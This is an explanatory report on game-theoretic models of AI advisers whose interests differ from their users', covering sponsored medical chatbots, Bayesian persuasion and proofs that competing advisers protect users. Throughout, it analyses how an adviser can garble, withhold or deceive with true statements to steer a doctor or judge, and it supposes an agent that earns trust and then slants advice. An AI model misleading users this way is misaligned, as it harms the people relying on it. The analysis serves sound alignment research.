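# Whether strategic AI agents gain by misleading their users, and how equilibrium analysis treats it

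## Users, AI advisers and what each wants

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies what an informed party tells a less informed one, who then decides what to do, when their interests differ. Researchers developed the theory to study sellers, experts and lobbyists, and now apply it to AI systems too. In this report, an adviser is an AI system that informs a user and has its own preferences about what she does. The provider is the company that builds the adviser and determines how it will behave.

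*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several medical language models about her patients. She wants the best treatment for each of them. The models also favour better treatment, other things being equal, but each was built or is sponsored by a drug company and leans towards that company's products. Whether such a model gains by misreporting what it knows, or by withholding some of it, is a separate question from whether the doctor is worse off as a result, because slanted advice may still be better than none. Both questions arise for any user who must act on a fact that an adviser can see and she cannot. The paper mainly studies competition among several such advisers, which under certain conditions leaves the doctor about as well off as one adviser with exactly her aims would.

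### Where an adviser's own interest comes from

In the drug example, the adviser cares what the user does. The most obvious reason for an adviser to care is sponsorship. Politics is another, and Collina and colleagues point to existing concern that developers train their models to pull users towards the developers' own views.

OpenEvidence, a conversational search engine that answers doctors' questions from journals and guidelines, is funded by companies with a stake in what those doctors prescribe. Nearly two in three doctors in the United States rely on it, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, and the company expects between $400 million and $500 million from advertisers this year. Many of those advertisers make drugs or medical devices, according to an NBC News story relayed by SoylentNews. This doesn't show that advertisers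 shape the answers, and Avvenire remarks that nobody claims they choose the therapies.

General chatbots have moved the same way. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, on its free tier and its low-cost Go tier. By the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and most campaigns either paid by the click or bid for a measured outcome. Either way, the provider's income depends on what the user does next. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported more than 100,000 advertisers.

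OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements carry a label, appear separately from the answers and do not influence them, and that during the test the company kept them away from topics such as health and politics. This is a promise about how the adviser behaves, but OpenAI still has an interest in clicks, and the evidence so far that it keeps the promise comes from OpenAI itself.

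A provider can also earn money from use, through subscriptions or by charging software developers for each call to a model. Such a provider benefits when the doctor comes back, whether the doctor chose drug A or drug B. Among other things, this gives it a motive to make its model sound surer than the evidence allows. Advertising adds to this motive because the provider can only show advertisements to users who keep coming back.

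Misalignment can also arise without a commercial motive, when a developer aims at exactly the user's goals and misses. Collina and colleagues treat training as a random draw in which the model ends up with the user's preferences on average, but any one model's preferences may be far from them. In that case the AI system, not the company behind it, has an interest of its own. Collina and colleagues mostly write as if companies were the strategic actors, but the mathematics is the same if, as they note, AI systems that train other AI systems take the companies' place.

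### The doctor's problem in small numbers

Suppose two drugs, A and B, treat the same illness, and for any given patient one of them works better. The doctor does not know which one. This unknown fact, which determines her best action, is called the *state*. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. The doctor gets 1 point if she prescribes the better drug and 0 otherwise. Each adviser also gets 1 point if she prescribes the better drug, plus 2 points if she prescribes its sponsor's product. These numbers are invented for illustration.

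| Better drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Adviser sponsored by A's maker | Adviser sponsored by B's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The average of the two advisers' utilities is the doctor's utility plus 1 in every row. Each sale one sponsor wins is a sale the other loses, so the advisers' biases cancel in the average. Collina and colleagues chose the drug example for this feature. If the doctor had only one adviser, that adviser's bias would remain.

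The doctor's *prior* is what she believes before she hears any advice, here that A is better for 30 patients in 100. *Expected utility* weights each outcome's utility by its probability, so prescribing A to everyone gives her 0.3 and prescribing B gives her 0.7. Her *best response*, the choice with the highest expected utility given what the others do, is B.

Now the doctor consults the adviser sponsored by A's maker, which knows the better drug for every patient. (In Collina and colleagues' model, the doctor also makes observations when examining the patient that the adviser lacks, but this small example leaves them out.) If the adviser always names the better drug, the doctor prescribes correctly every time and gets 1 point per patient. The adviser gets 3 points for each of 30 patients and 1 point for each of the other 70, an average of 1.6 per patient.

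Suppose the adviser follows a different rule. It names A for all 30 patients who need A and for 20 of the 70 who need B, and it names B for the other 50. The doctor knows the rule but not which patients fall under which part of it. Of the 50 patients for whom the adviser names A, 30 need it, so when she hears "A", her *posterior*, or belief after the message, is a 60% probability that the patient needs A. Prescribing A is still her best response, with an expected payoff of 0.6 against 0.4 for B. She is right for 80 of the 100 patients, so her average payoff is 0.8. The adviser gets 90 points from the 30 patients who need A, 40 from the 20 who need B but get A, and 50 from the other 50, an average of 1.8 per patient.

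So the adviser gains 0.2 by blurring the two groups of patients, and the doctor loses 0.2 compared with having an adviser that tells her everything. She is still 0.1 better off than with no adviser.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. Honest advice and a doctor who follows every recommendation are not an equilibrium here, because the adviser can raise its utility from 1.6 to 2.3 by recommending A for all 100 patients. It is an equilibrium for the adviser to recommend A for everybody and the doctor to ignore it and prescribe B. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the adviser's recommendations give the doctor no information and she ignores them. Each gets a utility of 0.7, less than under honest advice, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

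The rule that earned the adviser 1.8 would also fail if the adviser could choose its words afresh for each patient, because it would then name A every time and the doctor would stop listening. The rule must therefore be fixed in advance, as Collina and colleagues assume. Each provider first sets a *conversation rule*, which fully specifies what its adviser says given what it knows and the conversation so far. The user learns the rules and then chooses how to question the advisers and how to act. Fixing the rule in this way is called *commitment*. Their practical example is a company that freezes the weights of one version of a model and deploys it. In the equilibrium they study among providers, none gains by switching to another rule, given the other providers' rules and the user's best response to all of them.

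### Lying, withholding, garbling and deceiving

Whether the adviser lies when it names A for a patient who needs B depends on the wording. If the screen shows "A is the better drug for this patient", the statement is false for 20 of the 50 patients for whom the adviser names A. If it shows "A is a reasonable choice for this patient" in the same 50 cases, and A is acceptable for all of them, every statement is true. A doctor who knows the adviser's rule still infers a 60% chance that A is the better drug, and nobody's utility changes.

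*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes a message's words from its effects, and defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. Whether a message is a lie therefore depends on its words, their accepted meaning and the speaker's beliefs, not on the listener. A message is true if its accepted meaning includes the actual state, and the whole truth if that meaning includes no other state. An adviser who says "A is a reasonable choice" while knowing that B is better tells the truth but not the whole truth. This is *withholding*, which means leaving out something one knows without saying anything false.

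*Garbling* means sending the same message in different states, which loses information. It is a property of the adviser's whole rule, so a user cannot detect it from a single message. Withholding and garbling often occur together, but not always. For example, an adviser might recommend A when A is better and otherwise make no recommendation. A doctor who knows this rule can infer from silence that B is better, and so loses no information. There is *full disclosure* when the user can recover everything the adviser knows, even if the adviser says little. An outright lie can be harmless for the same reason. Sobel's examples are inflated sales talk and glowing letters of recommendation, whose false claims deceive no one when readers expect the exaggeration and discount it correctly.

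*Deceiving* is a matter of what the listener ends up believing. In Sobel's definition, a message m is deceptive in a given state if the speaker could have sent another message n that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Write μ(· | m) for the listener's beliefs after m. The message is deceptive if

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1,

where n leaves the true state some probability and ρ is a belief that gives it none. The beliefs after m are then those after n, diluted with something wholly wrong. For a patient who needs B, the message "A" leaves the doctor with 40% on the truth, while "B" would have left her with 100%. Here p is 0.4, and the message is deceptive under either wording. Misleading people with true statements is common enough to have a name of its own in the literature, paltering.

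Sobel defines deception by comparing what the listener believes about this patient with what she could have believed had the adviser spoken differently. Under this definition the doctor can be deceived even though she knows the adviser's rule, reasons correctly, and holds a 60% belief that is exactly right among the patients for whom the adviser names A. Sobel considers requiring that deception induce irrational beliefs, but rejects this because deception could then never occur in equilibrium. His definition suits the doctor's case because the harm falls on the 20 patients who get the wrong drug, and her being correct on average does not help them.

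Sobel distinguishes deception from harm, which he calls *damage* and which occurs when a message leads the listener to a worse decision than another available message would have. Deception can occur without damage, as when a physician spares a dying patient the details. The US Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if it materially affects consumers, so its notion is closer to Sobel's damage than to his deception.

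A recent experiment on drug advice shows that advertisements can influence AI recommendations without any false statement. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 12 models 33 clinical scenarios, with and without an advertisement for one of the drug options. The models chose the advertised drug in 35.0% of cases without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). When they picked that drug in open-ended answers, they disclosed the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. Advertisements for clinically inferior drugs had no clear effect. The shift occurred among treatments that a doctor could defend, so checking each answer for medical soundness would miss it.

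The experiment showed that commercial text can change which sound option a model recommends, often with no mention of that text in the answer. It did not show an adviser pursuing a sponsor's interest, because the researchers put the advertisement into the models' input themselves and no model or provider stood to gain from the choice. The researchers also did not track whether the advice affected actual prescriptions, as ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* notes.

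The analysis can leave open whether anyone meant to mislead the doctor. An adviser has an *incentive* to garble if its expected utility is higher under the garbled rule than under the honest one, as it is in the example (1.8 against 1.6). Some philosophers define a lie as requiring an intention to deceive. Sobel's definition does not, and although he informally describes deception as deliberate, his formal condition for it involves only messages and beliefs. This is useful for studying AI systems, because a company can arrive at the garbled rule without anyone choosing to deceive. Suppose that a provider tests many versions of a model and keeps whichever brings in the most revenue per conversation. If revenue rises with sales of drug A, the version that names A for 20 patients too many will tend to be kept, even if no engineer ever looked at those 20 cases and the model has no representation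 of what the doctor believes.

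## What a single AI adviser gains by hiding information

The drug adviser can earn more than the 1.8 points per patient it got from the garbled rule. Suppose it names A for all 30 patients who need A and for 30 of the 70 who need B, instead of 20. When the doctor hears "A", her posterior probability that the patient needs A is exactly 50%, so prescribing A is still a best response. The adviser's average rises to 1.9, while the doctor is right for 70 patients in 100, the same as with no adviser. If the adviser named A for even one more patient who needs B, the doctor would stop following the recommendation.

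Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out the general theory of such rules. Their model has a sender, here the adviser, and a receiver, here the user. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lays out the order of moves. The sender first chooses a rule, which gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees which rule the sender chose. Chance then picks the state, and a message goes out with the probability that the rule gives it in that state. The receiver reads the message, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. Bayes' rule is

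P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message).

The receiver is never naive in this model. She knows that the sender picked the rule to steer her, and she allows for it.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge who initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows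 that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

### Why a known rule cannot mislead on average

An adviser whose rule the user knows cannot push her beliefs in one direction on average. Weight each posterior by the probability of the message that leads to it, and the sum is the prior:

Σ P(m) × P(guilty | m) = Σ P(guilty and m) = P(guilty),

where the sums run over all messages m. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge ends up at a 50% probability of guilt for 60% of defendants and at zero for the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 is 0.3, where she started. If one message makes her readier to convict, another must make her less ready. Her beliefs are also well calibrated, as Kamenica points out: of all the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty, half are.

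Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, so Bayes' rule imposes no other limit. To give the receiver posterior μ with probability τ, the sender transmits the matching message in state ω with probability μ(ω) × τ / μ₀(ω), where μ₀ is the prior. For innocent defendants in the prosecutor's investigation, this probability is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three in seven.

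The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 50%. She would acquit at her prior of 30%, so he loses nothing by convincing her that some defendants are certainly innocent. This lets him raise her belief about the others to 50%, where she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can always gain in this way if there is some possible finding it would want the receiver to act on, and if the receiver's choice stays the same when her belief moves slightly away from the prior.

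A user who knows the adviser's rule for sending messages and reasons correctly can't end up worse off, in expectation, than with no adviser, because she could always ignore the messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. Such a user loses only the information that a misaligned adviser withholds from her.

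### A judge with one adviser

In an appendix, Collina and colleagues also use a court case, but they add a defender, change the payoffs, and change the prior probability of guilt to 2/3. The table shows the three parties' payoffs side by side.

| Defendant | Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Acquit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guilty | Convict | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Innocent | Acquit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
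| Innocent | Convict | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The prosecutor always prefers a conviction, and more strongly if the defendant is guilty. The defender always prefers an acquittal, and more strongly if the defendant is innocent. In every row, the judge's utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defender's. If she expects the same utility from both verdicts, she acquits.

With no advice, the judge convicts everybody, because that gives her 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, while acquitting everybody gives her 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. If she knew the truth, she would always reach the right verdict and get 2. An adviser who shared her utility exactly would tell her the truth, so her *aligned benchmark*, the utility she would get from such an adviser, is also 2.

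Suppose the prosecutor is her only adviser. She already convicts everybody, which is his best outcome, so one of his best rules is to tell her nothing. He gets 5/3 that way, whereas under full disclosure he would lose the convictions of the innocent and get 4/3. He could do equally well by releasing any evidence that never brings the probability of guilt down to a half. She would still convict everybody, and her expected utility would still be 5/3.

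The defender cannot afford silence, which would give him 0. If he discloses everything, the judge acquits the innocent and he gets 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. He does better by reporting some of the guilty as innocent as well. Let x be the share of guilty defendants that he reports as innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", the probability that the defendant is guilty is

(2/3 × x) / (2/3 × x + 1/3) = 2x / (2x + 1).

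She acquits as long as this is at most 1/2, which holds for x up to 1/2. In that range the defender gets 2/3 + 2x/3 and the judge gets 2 − 2x/3, so she loses whatever he gains. He chooses x = 1/2. Of 300 defendants, 200 are guilty. He reports 100 of them as guilty and the other 100 as innocent, along with the 100 who are innocent. The judge acquits with probability 2/3, although only a third of defendants are innocent.

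| Advice | Share convicted | Judge | Prosecutor | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best rule | all | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Defender's best rule | 1/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Full disclosure | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The judge expects a payoff of 5/3 with either adviser, the same as with no advice. Without advice, she convicts everyone. The prosecutor's reports never change her verdicts, so they can't raise her payoff. The defender's reports do change her verdicts, and a third of them leave her certain of the truth, but she gains nothing from them either. She would have convicted the defendants he reports as guilty anyway, and for those he reports as innocent, she expects the same payoff from acquitting as from convicting.

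Kamenica and Gentzkow find best rules like these from a graph. It plots the adviser's expected utility against the user's belief, with a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve. The height of the string at the prior is the most the adviser can get, and the best rule produces the posteriors where the string rests on the curve. If μ is the probability of guilt, the defender's curve is 2 − μ up to μ = 1/2, where the judge acquits, and zero beyond it. The string is straight between μ = 1/2, where its height is 3/2, and μ = 1, where its height is zero. At the prior of 2/3 its height is 1, which is the defender's utility in the table. The prosecutor's curve is zero up to μ = 1/2 and 1 + μ beyond it. This curve already touches its string at 2/3, so the prosecutor can't do better than to say nothing.

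Whether the judge would do better with both advisers at once depends on what each adviser expects the other to do. If each used the rule it would use as the only adviser, she would still expect 5/3, because the prosecutor would say nothing and she would learn only from the defender's reports.

### How much can get through

Two verdicts and two states make a very small example, and the user's gain need not be zero in larger ones. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a single misaligned AI adviser when there are many facts to learn. The state is a list of n yes-or-no facts. The user gets 1 point for each fact she guesses correctly, and the AI gets 1 point for each fact she guesses to be a "yes", whether or not it is. Write R₀ for the user's expected score from her prior alone. Several rules may be equally good for the AI, so write R_max for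 her score under whichever of those is kindest to her. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

A perfect score is n, so an AI that follows its own best rule closes at most half of the gap between no advice and perfect knowledge. The user can expect to guess at least half of the facts correctly without help, so R_max is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The proof starts by adding the two parties' points. For a fact whose answer is "no", the user's point for a correct guess and the AI's point for a guessed "yes" can't both occur, so the total is at most 1. For a "yes" it is at most 2. This caps the expected total, and the user's expected score can be no more than that cap minus the AI's. Yachbes and Tardos then construct a rule that gives the AI a decent score under any prior. The AI draws a second, imaginary list of facts at random from the prior and shows the user both lists without telling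 her which is real. Where the lists differ, she considers each equally likely to be right, so guessing "yes" wherever either list has a "yes" is a best response. The AI's best rule must give it at least as high a score as this one, which limits how much the user can score.

When the facts are statistically independent, the user gains nothing, and R_max equals R₀, because the AI can treat each unlikely "yes" as the defender treats innocence, mixing in just enough false cases to leave her undecided. Correlation can prevent this, because a message about one fact then also reveals something about others. Yachbes and Tardos found a prior over six facts under which the user's score rises to 39/31 of what she gets alone. The largest possible gain in their model is therefore between about 26% and 50%, though she may gain less.

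The AI in that model cares only about hearing "yes". An adviser whose interests overlap with the user's may disclose more, but how much doesn't depend only on how far apart their aims are. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with a lobbyist and a politician. The politician wants to set a policy equal to ω, the socially best level, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme policy above 1 and α measures how much his preferred policy depends on ω. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one he or she wants. The lobbyist's expected utility is then a constant plus (2α − 1) times the average square of the politician's estimate of ω. Giving her more information spreads out her estimates, which raises that average. He therefore discloses everything if α is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below 1/2.

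The extreme policy ω* does not affect this choice. A lobbyist can want a policy far from the one the politician wants and still tell her all he knows, as long as his preferred policy depends enough on the facts. The drug adviser also had a fixed bias, 2 points for every sale of A, and that was enough to make it garble its information because the doctor could only choose one drug or the other. If she can adjust her choice by degrees, as with a dose, a fixed bias may not reduce disclosure.

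The user's own information also helps her. Leaving her belief at exactly 50% requires knowing what she believed beforehand. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when the receiver has private information, such as a doctor's examination of her patient, she may no longer be exactly undecided after the sender's message. They also note that their judge, on seeing evidence of guilt, would gain from even a little more information. Similarly, a user who is undecided between two choices has a lot to gain from a second source.

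### Lies that the user can decode

None of these calculations asked whether the adviser's statements were true. Suppose the defender reverses every report, saying "innocent" of each guilty defendant and "guilty" of each innocent one. Every report is a lie. A judge who knows the rule convicts when she hears "innocent", acquits when she hears "guilty" and expects 2, the same as under full disclosure. The defender gets 2/3, the same as if he had been completely honest. (A judge who took the reversed reports literally would get every verdict wrong and expect only 1.)

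Sobel proves a general version of this for *cheap talk*, communication in which messages are free, unverifiable and not fixed in advance. If the speaker swaps the messages in any equilibrium one for one and the listener reinterprets them to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. Sobel concludes that whenever messages influence the listener in equilibrium, the speaker lies in some equilibrium with the same outcomes. The argument is simpler when the speaker fixes a rule in advance, because the listener can use the rule to work out what each message means.

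The defender's best rule does harm because it gives 100 guilty and 100 innocent defendants the same label, and a judge cannot tell them apart however the label is interpreted. The reversed rule keeps the two groups under different labels, so a judge who knows what the labels mean loses no information.

Requiring every statement to be true doesn't help the user much either. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow reports everything he finds and still doubles the conviction rate, because he chooses what to look for. They also consider a sender who publicly chooses an investigation, sees the result in private and may withhold any of it, but cannot make a false claim. The equilibrium outcomes are the same as when he must report everything. An AI adviser could likewise search selectively for evidence on its sponsor's drug and faithfully report what it finds. The doctor may then learn no more than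 she would from an adviser that searched everywhere and garbled the results, and checking each statement against the evidence behind it would reveal no errors.

### Why honesty is not a separate variable

Collina and colleagues write the conversation rule of adviser i as a function that gives a probability for each possible next message:

C_i : X × H → Δ(M),

where X is the set of things the adviser might know, H the set of possible conversation histories, M the set of messages and Δ(M) the set of probability distributions over messages. If the adviser speaks only once and the user asks nothing, this is the same as the sender's rule in Bayesian persuasion.

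Such functions include truthful reporting, silence (sending the same message whatever the adviser knows), the defender's half-and-half rule, and the reversed rule. Because the output can depend on the conversation so far, an adviser can also answer the first question truthfully and slant its answer to the follow-up. Collina and colleagues give the practical example of a model together with its provider's safety layer and refusal policy, so a refusal to answer is also part of the rule.

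The analysis therefore doesn't need a variable for honesty. A provider compares all the rules available to it, including those that involve lying or staying silent, and picks the one that gives it the highest expected utility. If a theorem shows that the user does well in every equilibrium, the result already allows for providers that would lie whenever it benefited them, so nobody has to assume or verify that providers are honest.

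Two rules that lead to the same actions in the same states give everyone the same payoffs, however different their messages look in a transcript. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any rule there is another with the same outcomes in which the sender simply recommends an action and the receiver always follows the recommendation. In the defender's case, the recommendation would be "acquit" or "convict".

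The adviser's knowledge limits which rules it can follow, because it cannot disclose a fact it doesn't have. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) considers providers that hold different private information, so one may be unable to carry out another's rules. It singles out *shared conversation rules*, which any of the providers could implement.

In the model of Collina and colleagues, a provider's utility depends only on the state and on what the user does. Leaving honesty out makes the model less realistic, because it cannot include a fine for false advertising, which depends on the words used, or a developer's wish to have a truthful model for its own sake. Economists have studied speakers who lose utility when they lie. Such a penalty would change which words an adviser uses, but not necessarily what the user learns, since the drug adviser can garble its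 information just as well with true statements.

### The case for commitment

All of this assumes the adviser sticks to its rule. Otherwise the defender, like the drug adviser, would give his favoured answer every time. The judge would then ignore him and convict everybody, leaving him with 0, a full point less than he gets when bound by the rule.

Collina and colleagues argue that current AI systems are bound in roughly this way. A provider trains a model at great expense before release, and the weights then stay the same while people use it. The model carries little over from one session to the next, so it doesn't adapt its strategy to a user as a human adviser might. The user never reads the rule, but she knows it indirectly from which product she is using and how it has answered her and other people in the past.

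Kamenica uses schools to explain how commitment can arise. A school may know each student's ability before it decides how to grade, but it can still commit to a grading policy because the policy is public and applies to many students, so employers know what they can infer about ability from a grade. A school that gives only coarse grades can improve its students' job prospects without fooling any employer. Like the school, a deployed model applies one policy to many cases.

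Commitment can also come from outside the adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention prosecutors' legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and the rule that researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. A long-lived adviser may also keep to its rule to protect its reputation, although this works only under certain conditions.

The argument from fixed weights supports the claim that the rule stays the same better than the claim that the user knows it. To discover that half of the guilty defendants are reported "innocent", the judge would have to learn afterwards who was guilty, for many defendants. A doctor has the same difficulty when she sees only how a patient did on the drug she prescribed, and not how that patient would have done on the other one. The rule can also change while the weights stay fixed, because it includes any safety layer or refusal policy,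 and a provider can change either without retraining the model.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender that can commit gains at least as much as it would from any other form of communication with the same rational receiver. The drug adviser's 1.9 and the defender's 1 are therefore the most either can get from a user who reasons correctly, even without commitment. But we cannot infer from this how much the user learns when the adviser is free to change its behaviour.

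Collina and colleagues expect AI agents to keep more state and change more over time, which they say may make models without commitment, such as cheap talk, more relevant. An agent that remembers a user between sessions could give her good advice until she relies on it and then start to slant its answers, and she would have no warning from the earlier sessions.

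## Why competition between advisers protects the user

The prosecutor could stay silent, and the defender could mix guilty defendants with innocent ones, because the judge had nobody else to ask. If she consults both, each must account for what the other will reveal. Collina and colleagues prove that the user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned adviser, provided that the advisers' biases roughly cancel and that an aligned adviser could tell her everything she needs to know.

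### The order of moves

The game runs as follows.

1. The providers fix their advisers' conversation rules, all at the same time.
2. The user sees the rules. She decides how to question the advisers and how to act on what she hears.
3. Chance draws the state, what the user observes and what the advisers observe. Every adviser observes the same thing.
4. The user talks to all the advisers in parallel for a set number of rounds. Each adviser sees only its own conversation with her.
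5. The user acts, and her action and the state determine everyone's utility.

The user can use the advisers in many ways. For instance, she may ask them all the same question, then show the most promising answer to the others and ask them to criticize it.

Because the rules are already fixed when the user chooses, she doesn't have to guess what the advisers will do. Only the providers need to be in equilibrium with one another. Rules C₁, …, C_k form a Nash equilibrium if, for every adviser i and every other rule C′ that it could follow,

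E[Uᵢ | C₁, …, Cᵢ, …, C_k] ≥ E[Uᵢ | C₁, …, C′, …, C_k],

where Uᵢ is adviser i's utility and the user best-responds on both sides.

### Biases that cancel

*Market alignment* means that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, shifted by a constant, stays close to the user's own utility u. For every action a and state y,

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The weights w₁, …, w_k are non-negative and add up to 1. The constant c can be any number, because adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's preferences. The *alignment error* ε is the largest gap that remains under the best choice of weights and constant. The weights appear only in the proof, so nobody in the game has to know them, and the user doesn't use them to average the advisers' answers.

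In the drug example, the average of the two advisers' utilities was the doctor's utility plus 1, so weights of 1/2 and a constant of −1 give an alignment error of zero. Biases of unequal strength can also cancel. If the adviser sponsored by B's maker got 6 points per sale instead of 2, weights of 3/4 on A's adviser and 1/4 on B's would work, since 3/4 × 2 equals 1/4 × 6.

A missing sponsor does more harm. Suppose the maker of a third drug, C, sponsors no adviser. The average of the two advisers' utilities now includes an extra point when the doctor prescribes A or B, but not when she prescribes C. The best constant is halfway between 0 and 1, which leaves an error of 1/2. If each sale earned an adviser 0.2 points instead of 2, the error would be only 0.05.

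In the judge's case, the prosecutor's and defender's utilities add up to hers, so each has a weight of 1. The weights sum to 2, but Collina and colleagues point out that the sum doesn't affect the theorem that follows.

### Proof of the bound

Let C* be the rule that an adviser with exactly the user's utility would follow, and let B be the user's aligned benchmark, the utility she gets from C* alone. The proof also assumes the *identical induced distribution condition*. Under this condition, if one adviser switches to C* while the others keep their rules, the probability that the user takes a given action in a given state does not depend on which adviser switched.

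This holds whenever C* lets the user find her best action given everything that she and the advisers have observed. A doctor who learns that a patient needs B prescribes B, whether she heard it from B's adviser or from A's. The condition does not depend on what the advisers want, and it is met whenever messages can be detailed enough for an adviser to pass on all its observations.

Competition can fail to protect the user when advisers can communicate too little. If an adviser may answer only one yes-or-no question about ten drugs, even a perfectly aligned adviser can't tell the doctor everything she needs to know, so she relies on the other advisers for the rest. Which advisers those are depends on which one switched.

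For any equilibrium, E_eq denotes the average over actions and states, and E_sw denotes the same average after one adviser switches to C*.

1. E_sw[u] ≥ B. The user could ignore everyone except the adviser that switched, which would give her B, and her best response does at least as well.
2. E_sw[Uᵢ] ≤ E_eq[Uᵢ] for every adviser i. Otherwise adviser i would gain by switching, and the rules would not be an equilibrium.
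3. Σ wᵢE_sw[Uᵢ] ≤ Σ wᵢE_eq[Uᵢ]. The weights are non-negative, so multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up preserves the direction.
4. E_sw[Σ wᵢUᵢ] ≤ E_eq[Σ wᵢUᵢ]. The sum can move inside the average because, by the identical induced distribution condition, E_sw is the same for every i.
5. Market alignment puts Σ wᵢUᵢ within ε of u − c. The left side of line 4 is therefore at least B − c − ε, and the right side is at most E_eq[u] − c + ε.
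6. The constant c cancels, which leaves E_eq[u] ≥ B − 2ε.

This is Theorem 1 of Collina and colleagues. The idea is easiest to see when ε is zero, because the advisers' weighted total utility then equals the user's utility plus a constant. Anything that would make her better off also raises that total, so at least one adviser must also gain and would switch strategies.

In the doctor example with the unsponsored third drug and small sales bonuses, ε is 0.05. If the advisers know the best drug for each patient, the doctor therefore gets at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With the original bonuses, ε is 1/2 and the theorem guarantees her nothing.

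The abstract of an earlier version, *Alignment via Competition*, stated that the user can learn her best action in every equilibrium. The abstract of the 2026 version states instead that she gets the utility of that action. When ε is zero and C* would lead her to the best action, the two claims are equivalent, because she can reach that utility only by acting optimally every time. When ε is 0.05, the theorem does not rule out the doctor prescribing the wrong drug for one patient in ten.

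### The judge with both advisers

If the prosecutor and the defender each keep the rule that is best for a sole adviser, the judge still gets only 5/3, below her benchmark of 2, even though market alignment holds exactly. Collina and colleagues use this example to prove their Theorem 7, which shows that consulting advisers with opposite biases is not enough if each acts as though it were alone. The protection of Theorem 1 does not apply when providers ignore their rivals.

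These rules are not an equilibrium. The prosecutor gets 2/3 under them, and he would get 4/3 if he disclosed everything.

The prosecutor can do better than full disclosure. Of 300 defendants, the defender has put 100 guilty and 100 innocent ones under the label "innocent". Suppose the prosecutor reports 10 of the innocent ones truthfully and calls everyone else guilty. The judge acquits those 10. Of the other 190 that the defender calls innocent, 100 are guilty. That is just over half, so she convicts all 190. The prosecutor's average payoff rises to 490/300, or about 1.63. The proof uses the switch to C* only to test whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, which it can't be if an adviser would gain from the switch. An adviser might actually choose a different switch.

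| Prosecutor's rule | Defender's rule | Judge | Prosecutor | Defender | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Reports half the guilty as innocent | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Prosecutor |
| Discloses everything | Reports half the guilty as innocent | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | Prosecutor |
| Discloses everything | Discloses everything | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | Nobody |
| Reverses every report | Reverses every report | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | Nobody |

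In the last row of the table, both advisers use the reversed rule, which the judge can decode. If one adviser switched to another rule, she would still learn everything from the other's reports, and no verdict would change. Neither adviser gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though every report is false. It is also an equilibrium for one adviser to tell the truth and the other to reverse it. The judge then hears contradictory reports about every defendant and still gets 2.

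Theorem 1 therefore bounds the user's loss, but it does not show that competition makes advisers honest. It also assumes that the judge knows which reports to reverse.

If a second prosecutor replaces the defender, the judge loses this protection. When both prosecutors stay silent, the judge convicts everybody and gets 5/3. Neither prosecutor wants to switch, because this is the best outcome either could have. Their utilities are identical, so any weighted average of them is that same utility, which leaves an alignment error of 1. The theorem then guarantees the judge only 2 − 2 = 0, well below what she could get without any advice. Adding more prosecutors would not help her either.

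### Why the bound has to cover every equilibrium

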